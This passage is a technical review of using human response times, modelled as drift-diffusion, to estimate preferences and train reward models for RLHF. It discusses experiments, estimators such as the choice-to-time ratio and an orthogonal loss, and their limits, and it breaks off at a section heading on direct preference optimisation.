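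In the snack experiment, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a 3 Musketeers bar, answering yes or no ten times per snack. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports that Clithero fitted an EZ-diffusion model to these answers and their response times, then tested it on the same people's choices between pairs of snacks that were not in the fitting data. The EZ-diffusion model has the same S-shaped curve for choices as the logistic model, so its improvement over the logistic model probably comes from the response times.

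A 2026 reanalysis of the data, *Is Complexity the Problem?*, helps explain how. For two of the snacks, 26 of the 31 people answered each question the same way all ten times. Of these, seven always preferred both snacks to the reference, and four always preferred the reference to both. Those eleven people's choices don't show which of the two snacks they like better. But if someone says yes to one snack faster than to the other, the DDM can use the difference to predict which one they prefer.

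In the talk *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, Clithero reported that response times improved predictions slightly when two snacks were very similar or very different in value, and substantially for cases in between. This is plausible because choices between snacks of nearly equal value are close to random under any model, and choices between snacks of very different value are easy to predict without response times.

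Another talk, *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions*, reports similar results from consumer-choice experiments. The DDM predicted choices better than a standard choice-only model, and its advantage was larger for people who were not in the training data than for further choices by people who were. Better predictions for new people would be the more useful improvement for a developer who wants a reward model to predict future users' choices well.

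### Recovering values that are already known

When people choose between snacks, nobody knows the true value of each option. *Measuring Utility with Diffusion Models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by reanalysing two experiments in which people had first learned what each option was worth. In one, 20 people learned how likely each of six Japanese characters was to pay a fixed reward, with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and then chose between every pair of characters. In the other, 70 people learned the money values of 12 colours and chose between panels of six coloured squares.

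Their estimator starts with the log-odds of each choice, which equal $2av$ in the notation used here. Log-odds from real data do not quite add up across pairs, so the estimator adjusts them until they do. It then calculates the boundary $a$ from the mean times and divides the adjusted log-odds by $2a$ to get the drifts. On average, the recovered values rose linearly with the reward probability of the characters and almost linearly with the money value of the panels. Individual people's values were less regular.

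The estimator recovered the known values, but the response times contributed little. They enter only through $a$, a single number that scales all the values together, so the relative spacing of the values comes from the choices. The estimator had a smaller error than ordinary logistic regression on the coloured panels, but not on the characters (p = 0.18). That advantage comes from making the log-odds add up, and Berlinghieri and colleagues note that the estimator needed only choice data for this comparison.

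The response times do provide a separate test of the model. Because the model uses one boundary for all pairs, the recovered values have to predict how the mean time changes from pair to pair. They did so well, except that people chose between two high-value options faster than predicted. Other experiments have found the same. If this also holds for text, raters would appear to have a stronger preference between two excellent answers than between two mediocre ones that differ by the same amount.

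### Phone users and advertisements

Field data are much rarer. *Split-second Decision-Making in the Field* (Chiong, Shum and colleagues, 2018), the draft of a paper published in 2024, studied 194,510 showings of one video advertisement in a mobile game. After 30 unskippable seconds, users either clicked through to an app store or went back to their game, and only 2.09% clicked through.

A logistic model fitted to the choices estimated the net utility of clicking at −3.84. The simple DDM, which also used response times, estimated a drift of −0.67. Nearly all of this sixfold gap comes from the models' different units, though the draft treats it as a substantive difference. By the formula in the previous section, the logistic estimate should equal the drift multiplied by twice the boundary, which was estimated at 2.89. This gives −3.87. Both models describe the same click rate, and with only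 one advertisement and a single drift for all users, response times can do little except set the scale.

The response times did show that the simple model was wrong for these users. Those who clicked through took 4.97 seconds on average and those who went back took 4.14, but a single fixed drift implies equal average times. Chiong and colleagues explain the difference by assuming that users begin to form an opinion while the video is still playing, so the evidence does not start at zero when the buttons appear. Differences between users could produce the same pattern, since many of the few who clicked through were probably close to indifferent.

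The model's practical implications depend on how it treats differences between users. Chiong and colleagues used the same choices and response times in two versions of the model to simulate making the advertisement skippable from the start. When they assumed identical users, the predicted click rate rose from 2.7% to 3.4%. When they let the drift depend on details such as the type of phone and the volume setting, the predicted average fell from 3.4% to 3.1%.

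The published paper, *Combining Choice and Response Time Data*, also reports that its estimated utilities correlate positively with measures of engagement with the advertisement that were not used in the fit. This is better evidence than the gap between the two coefficients because it compares the estimates with users' other behavior. It does not show how much worse the estimates would have been without response times.

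### Deadlines, delays and longer decisions

In all of these decisions, people could answer as soon as they had made up their minds, or nearly so. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, restricted when people could answer for some choices. They had 102 people make 200 choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. Half of the choices had no time limit. For a quarter, people had to answer within two seconds, and for the remaining quarter they had to look at the options for ten seconds before answering.

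Without a time limit, stronger preferences went with faster answers, with a t-statistic of −9.7. Under the two-second deadline, the link was somewhat weaker but still clear, at −7.2. After the enforced ten-second delay, it nearly vanished, at −1.7 (p = 0.086), although each comparison used the same number of choices. Chen and Krajbich attribute this to many people having decided before the delay ended, so the recorded times no longer showed when they had decided.

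The deadline also made selfish people more selfish and generous people more generous. In the simple DDM, less time means a lower boundary, which should move choices closer to 50–50. Chen and Krajbich attribute the shift to starting points biased towards each person's usual choice. A method that assumes a central starting point would count this bias as strength of preference.

People can take in a snack, a gamble or a pair of payments at a glance, but not two long chatbot answers. In the money experiments, one or two numbers also summarise everything the person cares about. Konovalov and Krajbich caution that their results come from decisions averaging one to three seconds and may not extend to slower, more complex ones. Kaufmann and colleagues describe response times as often noisy and confounded.

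Long texts may also recreate Chen and Krajbich's delay. If a rater decides halfway through the second answer but reads to the end, their response time depends mostly on the length of the text. An interface that locks the buttons for a minimum reading time, to discourage careless clicking, would also delay the response whenever a rater decides before the buttons unlock.

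## Estimating rewards from the ratio of choice to time

A developer who wants to train on response times needs a rule that turns them into rewards. The EZ-diffusion model supplies a short one. As before, $c$ is 1 if the rater picks A and $-1$ if the rater picks B, and $T$ is the decision time. The formulas for their averages share the factor $\tanh(av)$, which cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{\tanh(av)}{(a/v)\tanh(av)} = \frac{v}{a}$$

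An indifferent rater's mean choice is 0, so the ratio is also 0. The ratio is large when a rater quickly picks the same option nearly every time. A rater with $a = 1$ who always picks A, taking a third of a second on average, has a drift of about 3.

The identity holds for one rater, or for several raters with the same drift and boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* applies the same idea to groups of annotators with identical rewards. In a pool of raters who disagree, the ratio does not equal their average preference. Echenique and colleagues address this problem in their 2026 paper.

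### From logistic to linear regression

The identity is most useful when a developer pools answers about many different pairs. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li and colleagues describe each option by a list of numbers, its features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If $x$ is the difference between the features of A and B, and $\theta$ is the list of weights, the drift is $x^\top\theta$. A developer with choices alone has to find $\theta$ from

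$$P(c = 1) = \sigma\big(2a\,x^\top\theta\big)$$

which is logistic regression. With times as well, the equation becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{x^\top\theta}{a}$$

which is linear regression. The logistic curve flattens out when preferences are strong, but the ratio does not. It rises by the same amount when the drift goes from 3 to 4 as when it goes from 0 to 1.

Linear regression on the ratio gives $\theta/a$, since the boundary $a$ is usually unknown. This is enough for many purposes, because dividing every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking or comparisons of averages. In the drug-dose example from the first section, it would not change what the assistant should do. However, the boundary must be the same for every comparison. If a rater demands more evidence on medical questions than on spelling, the estimated medical preferences will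 be too weak.

Li and colleagues estimate the weights in three steps:

1. For each pair, average the choices and average the decision times, after subtracting a non-decision time that they take as known.
2. Divide the mean choice by the mean time.
3. Fit a straight-line relation between these ratios and the feature differences by ordinary least squares, counting each pair as many times as the rater answered it.

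In symbols, with $n_x$ answers on the pair with feature difference $x$,

$$\hat\theta = \Big(\sum_x n_x\, x x^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_x n_x\, x\, \frac{\sum_i c_{x,i}}{\sum_i t_{x,i}}$$

A computer can solve this in one step, whereas logistic regression requires repeated approximation. Fitting a full drift-diffusion model is too slow for a system that has to choose its next question while the rater waits.

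The choices and the times have to be averaged separately before one is divided by the other. Very quick answers produce very large ratios, so the ratio from a single answer overshoots on average. With $a = 1$, single-answer ratios average about 4 when the true drift is 3, and about 0.9 when it is 0.5. This bias fades only as answers on the same pair accumulate. The paper's main guarantee covers the case where the number of answers on every pair grows without limit, and Sawarni and colleagues object that preference data are rarely collected that way.

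### How much an answer is worth

Li and colleagues compare the two regressions by the weight that each pair receives in the formula for the estimate's variance. A higher weight means that answers on that pair pin the rewards down more tightly. With choices alone, the weight is

$$a^2\,\mathrm{Var}[c] = a^2\big(1 - \tanh^2(av)\big)$$

When the estimate also uses response times, an answer on a single pair has a weight of $\mathbb{E}[T]$, the mean decision time for that pair. The table gives the weights with and without times for $a = 1$. The last column divides the timed weight by the untimed weight, which gives the number of untimed answers that carry as much information as one timed answer.

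| Drift $v$ | Weight with choices only | Weight with choices and times | Untimed answers per timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.25 | 186 |

Response times improve the estimate a great deal when one option is much better than the other, but not at all when the two are equally good. For a single pair, using them never makes the estimate worse, provided that the model is correct and the developer knows the decision boundary.

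The paper's proof also gives a variance of about $1/(n\,\mathbb{E}[T])$ for the estimated drift when the boundary is known and there are $n$ answers on a pair. The product $n\,\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the expected total time the rater spends deciding. Precision depends only on that total, so forty quick answers are about as informative as ten slow ones that take the same time overall.

The theorem for many pairs is weaker than the table suggests. It bounds the variance by giving every pair the same weight, the smallest mean time among all the pairs in the data. If one pair has a drift of 4, every other pair gets a weight of 0.25, including the near-ties, whose choices alone have a weight close to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that adding times makes the estimate worse when most pairs are close, and Li and colleagues use simulations to examine this. Part of the weakness comes from the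 proof. For their own loss function, Sawarni and colleagues obtain a tighter guarantee, which averages over the pairs and does not depend on the fastest one. Part also comes from the estimator, because ordinary least squares weights all ratios equally, even though the ratio from a pair with a drift of 4 has four times the variance of the ratio from a tie with the same number of answers.

A more cautious rater widens the gap between the two methods. At a drift of 2, raising the boundary from 1 to 2 cuts the information in a choice to about a thirteenth, because the rater almost never picks the worse option. The same change doubles the information in a timed answer.

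### A hundred answers on each of two pairs

Suppose a rater with $a = 1$ answers 100 times on each of two pairs, one with a drift of 3 and the other with a drift of 4. On average, the rater picks the worse option 0.25 times on the first pair and 0.03 times on the second. There is about a 75% chance that the rater picks the better option in all 200 answers, which makes the choice records for the two pairs identical.

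The usual formula for a single pair also fails when the rater always makes the same choice, because the log-odds of a 100% share are infinite. A common fix is to replace the share with $1 - 1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of answers, as Li and colleagues do for the older estimators in their comparison. With 100 answers, the estimated drift is then 2.65 for both pairs. With 10 answers, it would be 1.47. The estimate therefore depends only on how many times the developer asked, not on how strongly the rater feels.

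The decision times distinguish the two pairs. The mean time is 0.33 on the first pair and 0.25 on the second, with standard errors of 0.019 and 0.012, so the gap is 3.6 times its own standard error. When the choices are unanimous, the ratio is one divided by the mean time, which gives estimates of about 3.0 ± 0.17 and 4.0 ± 0.20. To reach the same precision from choices alone, the developer would need about 3,400 answers on the first pair and nearly 19,000 on the second.

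The calculation assumes that the developer knows the decision time alone. If the non-decision time is 0.4 and the developer forgets to subtract it, drifts of 1, 3 and 4 give ratios of 0.66, 1.36 and 1.54. The order is still correct, but the strongest preference looks 2.3 times as strong as the weakest when it is actually four times as strong. The ratio can't exceed 2.5, however strong the preference is. An error in the non-decision time therefore most distorts the estimates of strong preferences, for which response times are most useful.

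### Asking questions on the rater's clock

Li and colleagues built their estimator for a system that chooses its own questions. They treat the task as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly tries options with uncertain payoffs and has to find a good one before its budget runs out. Here the learner asks a rater to compare two options at a time. Its budget is a fixed amount of the rater's time, and at the end it has to name the rater's favourite.

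The algorithm divides the time budget evenly into phases. At the start of each phase, it calculates how often to ask each question to compare the remaining options as precisely as possible. Because the rater's response times aren't known in advance, the algorithm draws questions at random in those proportions until the phase's time runs out. It then estimates the weights, ranks the remaining options by estimated reward and drops the lowest-ranked ones. In one simulation with 17 snacks, keeping the top sixth in each phase worked best, which left three snacks after the first phase and one after the second.

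When the budget is set in seconds, near-ties use more of it per answer than easy comparisons do. With $a = 1$ and a non-decision time of 0.4 seconds, an answer takes 1.4 seconds on average when the options are equally good and 0.65 seconds at a drift of 4. A budget of 300 seconds therefore allows about 214 answers on near-ties or 461 on easy comparisons.

This creates a dilemma for a learner that sees only choices, because only near-ties give it much information. Li and colleagues give two reasons to doubt an alternative design that deliberately favours near-ties. The answers take longer, and the learner doesn't know beforehand which pairs are close. Their formulas suggest that the second reason matters more. For pairs whose features differ by the same amount, a tie takes about twice as long to decide as a pair with a drift of 2, but the choice carries 14 times as much information. Close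 questions would therefore be worth the extra time if the learner could find them, but it has to choose them using its estimates from the previous phase, which are poor early on.

With response times, the learner has less need to guess which pairs will be informative. The weight of a timed answer is its mean decision time, so a second of deciding gives the same amount of information on every pair. The only difference between pairs comes from non-decision time, which adds the same delay to every question and so makes slow questions slightly more informative per second of total time than quick ones.

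*Beyond Labels* (2026) uses time only to choose questions, picking the one with the most expected information per second. To estimate how long questions take, it timed crowdworkers as they ranked sets of words by sentiment or selected a word from a set. Mean response times rose roughly linearly with the number of words, although individual times varied a lot. The method needs a forecast of how long a question will take, but it learns nothing from the actual response time. Li and colleagues' algorithm counts each second against the learner and also uses response times to estimate rewards.

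### Tests on simulated raters

The first test in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses artificial problems. The program generates ten random options with five features each and gives the rater's favourite one close rival. It multiplies all the features by a factor between 0.1 and 900 to make every preference weaker or stronger, and varies the boundary from 0.1 to 2.5. For each combination, it creates 100 problems and runs each 100 times, with 50 answers per run. The score is how often the estimated rewards rank the wrong option first.

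With choices alone, the error first falls as preferences get stronger, because the favourite stands out more, and then rises again as the choices become unanimous. Favouring near-ties helps at moderate strengths, although this test used the true preferences to find them. At high strengths this version fails too, because nearly every question is uninformative. The estimator that uses response times has a lower error than both. Its advantage is largest when preferences are strong and almost disappears when they are weak. This suggests that using times does not make estimates worse for close pairs, at least in this problem, although the theorem leaves that possibility open.

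The upper end of that range is unrealistic for humans, because a drift of 100 with $a = 1$ would mean an average decision time of a hundredth of a second. The slides for the paper's talk show only factors up to 10, and the advantage already appears there.

The second test uses three datasets of food choices. For each participant, Li and colleagues fitted an EZ-diffusion model with a linear reward, then used the fitted model to simulate responses to the learner's queries, repeating the simulation 300 times.

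| Task | Participants | Options for the learner | Mean boundary | Mean non-decision time | Budgets in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles between two foods | 42 | 31–95 | 1.44 | 0.75 s | 500 and 1,000 |
| Snack against a fixed reference | 31 | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 s | 100 and 300 |
| Choice between two snacks | 39 | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 s | 200 and 300 |

In all three versions, the learner named the wrong favourite less often when it used response times as well as choices. The version that favoured near-ties did worst of the three, now that it had to guess which options were nearly tied.

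Two older estimators were less consistent than the new one. The first converts each pair's share of picks into log-odds and ignores the times. The second, which Chiong and colleagues and Berlinghieri and colleagues used in different forms, multiplies the ratio $v/a$ by $av$, which is half the log-odds. The boundary $a$ cancels, leaving $v^2$, whose square root is the size of the drift. This recovers the drift in its own units, but the log-odds are again infinite when the answers for a pair are unanimous.

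These results measure how much response times would help if people answered exactly as the EZ-diffusion model describes. The boundaries, non-decision times and preferences were realistic because they came from participants' data, but the learner saw only simulated answers. In the third dataset, the simulated preferences were more regular than real ones, because each snack's reward was the participant's rating multiplied by a constant. The real response times from the same experiments could depart from the model in ways that the simulated ones cannot.

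When Li and colleagues gave the estimator full response times, without subtracting non-decision time, it found the favourite about as reliably as before. The same caution applies to this result, because the score measures only whether the learner identifies the right favourite. As the figures for drifts of 1, 3 and 4 show, failing to subtract non-decision time can preserve the order while badly distorting the differences, which a reward model depends on.

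### A loss that works with one answer per pair

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, the 2025 paper by Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, reaches the same ratio without averaging the answers on each pair first. Let $z$ be one recorded choice, $1$ or $-1$, let $t$ be its time, and let $g$ be the model's current guess at $v/a$ for that pair. The loss for this answer is

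$$\frac{t}{2}\,g^2 - z\,g$$

The loss has slope $t g - z$, so for a single answer the minimum is at $g = z/t$. For several answers on the same pair, the slopes add up and the minimum moves to the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the times. If a rater picks A twice, in 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, the separate ratios are 5 and 2, which average 3.5. The loss gives $2/0.7 = 2.86$ because the quick answer has less influence than in that average. With unlimited data, the minimum is at $\mathbb{E}[z]/\mathbb{E}[t]$, which is $v/a$.

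When every pair has only one answer, the losses still add up, and the shared weights $\theta$ connect the pairs. The average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}[t]\,\big(g - \tfrac{v}{a}\big)^2\Big]$$

where the inner average is over answers to one pair and the outer one is over pairs. Nothing but the correct ratio on every pair brings this to zero. Each pair's error also counts in proportion to its mean decision time, which is the weight that a single pair deserves and that ordinary least squares does not give it. If no setting of the model matches the true ratios, minimising the loss finds the closest match by the same measure, with slow pairs counting most.

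Under the simple drift-diffusion model, minimising this loss gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. So if the model is right, no other well-behaved estimator can give more precise estimates from the same choices and times in large samples.

The loss is also somewhat more robust than maximum likelihood. Suppose the evidence starts each trial at a random point that averages zero, instead of exactly halfway between the boundaries. The likelihood then depends on how the starting points vary and becomes hard to compute even in simple cases. The ratio is still $v/a$, because the second section's argument about the mean evidence at the moment of stopping depends only on the average starting point. The developer can therefore keep the same loss without knowing how the starting points vary.

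A constant bias in the starting point, however, distorts the ratio. For the second section's indifferent rater, whose evidence always starts a fifth of the way towards one option, the ratio would be 0.21 instead of 0 (with $a = 1$). If the bias is towards the left side of the screen, the developer can remove it by showing each option on a random side, so that the starting point averages zero relative to A and B.

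For rewards that are linear in the features, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan prove that a single pass through the data is enough. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each answer and averages all the successive weights at the end. The expected squared error of the estimated drifts is at most a constant divided by $n + 1$, where $n$ is the total number of answers. This $1/n$ rate means that four times as many answers halve the typical error.

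Logistic regression on choices alone also achieves a $1/n$ rate, so the advantage of using response times must be in the constant. For logistic regression, the constant depends on how flat the S-shaped curve is at the true rewards, and it grows exponentially as preferences get stronger. With response times, the constant grows no faster than the cube of the largest drift. The new bound also holds when some combination of features never varies in the data, a case where standard results for this type of loss give a slower rate.

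The guess $g$ can also come from a nonlinear model such as a neural network, but training may then stop at a local optimum, and the theory gives weaker bounds. Sawarni and colleagues start from the same ratio but build a different loss for such models, designed to tolerate errors in the estimated mean time.

### A test on recorded choices between payments

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan tested their loss on choices and response times from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues. In the experiment, 100 people each made about 141 choices between a sum of money now and ten dollars after a delay. For each person, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan trained a separate model on the first 100 choices, with one weight for money and one for delay, and used it to predict the remaining 40 or so.

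| Model | Data used for training | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion | Choices and times | 6.27% |
| Drift-diffusion | Choices only | 7.54% |
| Log-normal race | Choices and times | 12.15% |

The row with choices only is ordinary logistic regression, so the drop in error from 7.54% to 6.27% comes from adding response times. This removes about a sixth of the errors, or one wrong prediction for every two people. The improvement appears across nearly the whole range of people, from the most predictable to the least. It is small in absolute terms, but response times could add little in this test because 100 choices are plenty for estimating two weights. A test with 10 or 20 training choices would better match the situation of a developer with few labels and many features.

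The race model used response times but had the wrong account of how people decide, and its predictions were worse than those made from choices alone. This shows that using response times does not by itself improve predictions. Two of the race model's parameters were fixed at zero, but Echenique, Fallah and Jordan report that other specifications did not improve it much.

They also tested whether the drift-diffusion model could predict response times. After choosing the boundary that best matched each person's average time, they found that 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. They count this as accurate prediction, but if the model had the spread right, only about 70–85% of the times should fall that close to the mean. People's times therefore varied less than the model predicts. One likely reason is that the model treats the whole response time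 as decision time, when some of it may be a constant delay for reading and clicking, which raises the average without adding spread.

Including response times raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of people, making them appear more patient. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan trust the higher estimates because the model with times predicts choices better. That is a fair argument, but leaving out non-decision time could also shift the estimates, and better predictions on 40 similar questions don't show how much of the change is a correction.

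*Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences* (Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues, 2024) also uses data from people, but drops the assumption that reward is linear. It uses Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves of almost any shape and estimate the uncertainty at each point. One of its two versions approximates the full likelihood of the drift-diffusion model, so it uses the shape of the distribution of response times as well as the average. Adding response times improved predictions of unseen choices on three datasets covering perception and preferences.

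## Training neural reward models with response times

The ratio of mean choice to mean time gives a reward difference only if the developer knows both means. RLHF datasets usually contain one answer per pair, and a single decision time is a poor estimate of the mean. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a second neural network that predicts the mean decision time from the two options. The network can learn from one answer per pair because similar pairs should have similar mean times, so the noise averages out across them.

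The predictions will still be somewhat wrong, and most of the paper is about keeping those errors from affecting the learned rewards. Its main text fixes the boundary at 1, so the ratio equals the reward difference. It also treats the non-decision time as known and assumes all raters share one reward function.

### Errors in the predicted time

Let $Y$ be a recorded choice ($1$ for A, $-1$ for B), $T$ its decision time, $t$ the predicted mean time for the pair, and $r$ the reward difference that the model assigns to it. The mean choice should equal $r\,t$, so an obvious loss is

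$$(Y - r\,t)^2$$

For each pair, the average of this "naive" loss is lowest at $r = \mathbb{E}[Y]/t$, so an error in the predicted time $t$ directly causes an error in the estimated reward difference $r$. For example, if the true reward difference is 3, the true mean time is 0.33. If the network predicts 0.40 instead, the estimated difference is 2.49.

Predicting the mean time is also harder than it looks, because the mean time, $\tanh(r)/r$, is a nonlinear function of the features even when the reward is a weighted sum of them. A network that smooths over neighbouring pairs will probably predict times that are too long for the fastest pairs, and training with the naive loss will then underestimate the strongest preferences.

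### The orthogonal loss

Sawarni and colleagues add a correction:

$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,r_0 - r\,t\big)^2$$

Here $r_0$ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for example from an ordinary reward model trained on the choices. If the predicted times are right, $T - t$ averages to zero and the new term does not move the minimum. If the network predicts too long a time, $T - t$ is negative on average, and the term pushes the estimate back up.

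A few lines of algebra show how much of the error this removes. Write $r_*$ and $t_*$ for the true reward difference and mean time of a pair, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y] = r_* t_*$ and $\mathbb{E}[T] = t_*$. The average loss is lowest where

$$r\,t = r_* t_* - (t_* - t)\,r_0$$

Subtracting $r_* t$ from both sides and dividing by $t$ gives

$$r - r_* = \frac{(t - t_*)(r_0 - r_*)}{t}$$

The error in the final reward is the product of the errors in the predicted time and the rough reward. If both estimates are off by about 10%, the final reward is off by about 1%. If either is exactly right, the error in the other has no effect. In the example above, a rough estimate of 2.5 changes the naive answer from 2.49 to 2.91.

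Statisticians call such a loss Neyman-orthogonal. The predicted time and the rough reward are "nuisance" functions, which the developer needs only as a means of learning the final reward. A loss is Neyman-orthogonal if, at the true values, small errors in the nuisance functions change its slope with respect to the reward only by amounts on the order of the errors' squares or products, so its minimum hardly moves.

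The protection depends on a reasonable first estimate $r_0$. Setting $r_0 = 0$ recovers the naive loss, and the correction does more harm than good if the error in $r_0$ is larger than the true difference. Choice-only reward models can be that far off when preferences are strong. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example from the first section, two training runs fit the same choices almost equally well but gave reward differences of 3.9 and 9.2.

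### Two stages of training

The procedure with data-splitting is as follows:

1. Split the answers at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train the rough reward model on the choices with the usual logistic loss, and train the time network to predict $T$ with a squared-error loss.
3. Freeze both networks. On the second half, train the final reward model with the orthogonal loss.

The split matters because networks partly memorise their training data. If $t$ had been fitted to data that included an unusually quick answer, $T - t$ would be too close to zero for that answer, and the correction would no longer be independent of the noise it has to correct.

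Splitting the data leaves each stage with only half of it. In cross-fitting, the developer divides the answers into several parts and trains the nuisance models for each part on all the others, so every answer contributes to both stages. The developer can also run both stages on the full dataset, but Sawarni and colleagues' error bound for that version is weaker.

They also offer a shortcut that needs no time network. The developer computes $t = \tanh(r_0)/r_0$ from the rough reward, and the loss remains orthogonal. But an error in $r_0$ now also causes an error in $t$, and the result for a single pair can be very bad. With a true difference of 3, rough estimates of 2.5 and 4 lead to final estimates of 2.92 and 2.67, both improvements, but a rough estimate of 9 leads to −8.9, a strong preference for the wrong option. For strong preferences, the second stage turns $r_0$ into approximately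 $r_0(2 - r_0/r_*)$, which has the wrong sign whenever $r_0$ is more than twice the true value $r_*$. In a real network, neighbouring pairs would soften this effect. The guarantees don't rule it out, because they assume that the rough estimate is already close to the truth.

### How the error grows with the rewards

The main theoretical result is that, when rewards are linear in the features, the variance of the choice-only estimate can grow exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while that of the orthogonal estimate grows only polynomially. This is because choices become unanimous exponentially fast as the drift increases, but mean response times shrink only in inverse proportion to it.

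The size of this advantage depends on the mix of pairs. For a reward with a single weight, the table compares data in which every pair has the largest drift with data in which the drifts are spread evenly from zero up to the largest, in both directions. It gives the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the number of answers, calculated from the paper's formulas with $a = 1$. The last column uses the quadratic loss from the previous section, $\tfrac{T}{2}r^2 - Yr$, which does not need predicted times.

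| Pairs in the data | Choices only | Orthogonal loss | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drifts equal to 4 | 746 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All drifts equal to 8 | 2,200,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Drifts spread evenly up to 4 | 79 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Drifts spread evenly up to 8 | 622 | 21 | 16 |

Doubling the rewards multiplies the choice-only variance by about 3,000 when every preference is strong, but by only 8 when the data include near-ties, because near-ties still provide information. The exponential growth is therefore a worst case. Most preference datasets presumably contain some near-ties, so the gain from response times should be large but not exponential.

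The polynomial result also holds only with enough data. The rough reward model is trained on choices alone, and Sawarni and colleagues show that the bound on its error still grows exponentially with the rewards. Orthogonality moves that error into a term that shrinks faster as answers accumulate, so the error eventually becomes negligible, but this takes more answers when preferences are strong. A separate time network helps because an accurate $t$ keeps the product of the errors small even if $r_0$ is poor.

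The paper describes its estimator as achieving the same rate as an oracle that knows the true mean time of every pair. The comparison is slightly odd because, under the model, anyone who knew a pair's exact mean time would already know the size of the reward difference and would need the choices only for its direction.

### Three experiments with simulated raters

Sawarni and colleagues tested the logistic, naive and orthogonal losses in three settings, measuring the error in the estimated rewards. In the second and third settings, they also measured regret, the reward lost by picking whichever option the model scores higher.

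The first setting used linear rewards with 5 or 10 features and options drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1. The size of the true weights increased in steps, and the error at each step was averaged over ten datasets. The error of the logistic loss rose quickly as the weights grew, and the orthogonal loss had the lowest error of the three losses.

In the second, the true rewards for options with ten features came from random neural networks with two hidden layers. For each training-set size, the researchers drew three such networks, trained each reward model four times, and tested it on 3,000 new pairs.

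An appendix gives figures for a similar experiment with 2,000 pairs in which the developer does not know the boundary. These are three of its eleven boundary values:

| Boundary $a$ | Squared error: logistic | Naive | Orthogonal | Regret: logistic | Naive | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
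| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

As the simulated raters become more cautious, error rises by 54% with the logistic loss and by 10% with the orthogonal loss. This fits the theory, since cautious raters rarely pick the worse option.

The orthogonal correction makes less difference to regret. Using response times at all reduces regret by about 15%, and the orthogonal loss reduces it by at most a few percent more. The naive loss has slightly lower regret at two of the eleven boundaries, although the paper describes the orthogonal loss as consistently better. Choosing the better option requires only the right sign of the reward difference, and the orthogonal loss helps more with its size, which RLHF also needs. The table has no error bars. It also omits the spread of the true rewards, so it is hard to judge whether a squared error of 10 is large.

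The third experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that people generated from text prompts and compared. CLIP, a standard image-and-text model, turned each prompt and image into 1,024 numbers, and a four-layer network learned rewards from these. On 10,000 test pairs, the orthogonal loss had clearly lower error and regret than the other two losses.

The prompts and images are real, but the choices and response times are simulated. The "true" reward is the score from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. An EZ-diffusion process, with the difference in PickScore as its drift, generated each choice and response time. The loss assumes that raters follow this same process. The dataset also includes choices by real people, but the experiment did not use them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can train a network on realistic inputs if raters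 behave as assumed, but it provides no evidence that real raters behave this way.

### Unknown boundaries and delays

If the developer does not know the boundary $a$, the ratio gives only $r/a$. The orthogonal loss then needs a rough estimate of the same quantity, but logistic regression on choices gives $a\,r$ instead. Without knowing $a$, there is no way to convert one into the other. Sawarni and colleagues get round this by training a network to predict the mean choice, $y$, and using $y/t$ as the rough estimate:

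$$\Big(Y - (T - t)\,\frac{y}{t} - \frac{r}{a}\,t\Big)^2$$

The developer fits $r/a$ as a single quantity. The loss is still orthogonal, and for linear rewards it has the same variance as the original. As with the plain ratio, the boundary must be the same for every comparison.

Non-decision time is a bigger problem. The appendix argues that the loss is barely sensitive to a wrong value, because an error of $\epsilon$ seconds in the delay cancels in $T - t$. It does cancel there, but this means that the correction can no longer detect the error. The recorded times and the predicted times are both too long by $\epsilon$, and the last term still contains the inflated $t$. The estimate becomes

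$$r = r_*\,\frac{t_*}{t_* + \epsilon}$$

which is wrong to first order. With a true difference of 3 and a forgotten delay of 0.4, it is 1.36, exactly what the plain ratio gave in the previous section. Orthogonality protects against errors in the predicted times, not against errors in the recorded ones, so the paper's claim of near-insensitivity does not hold.

The shortcut without a time network does even worse. The recorded times include the delay but the computed $t$ does not, so the correction treats every answer as slower than expected. Even when the rough estimate is exactly right, omitting the same delay turns a difference of 3 into −0.6.

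Sawarni and colleagues note that, for text, non-decision time may depend on what the rater has to read. A time network trained on raw times would then learn reading time along with decision time, and the loss would shrink the reward differences between long answers more than those between short ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

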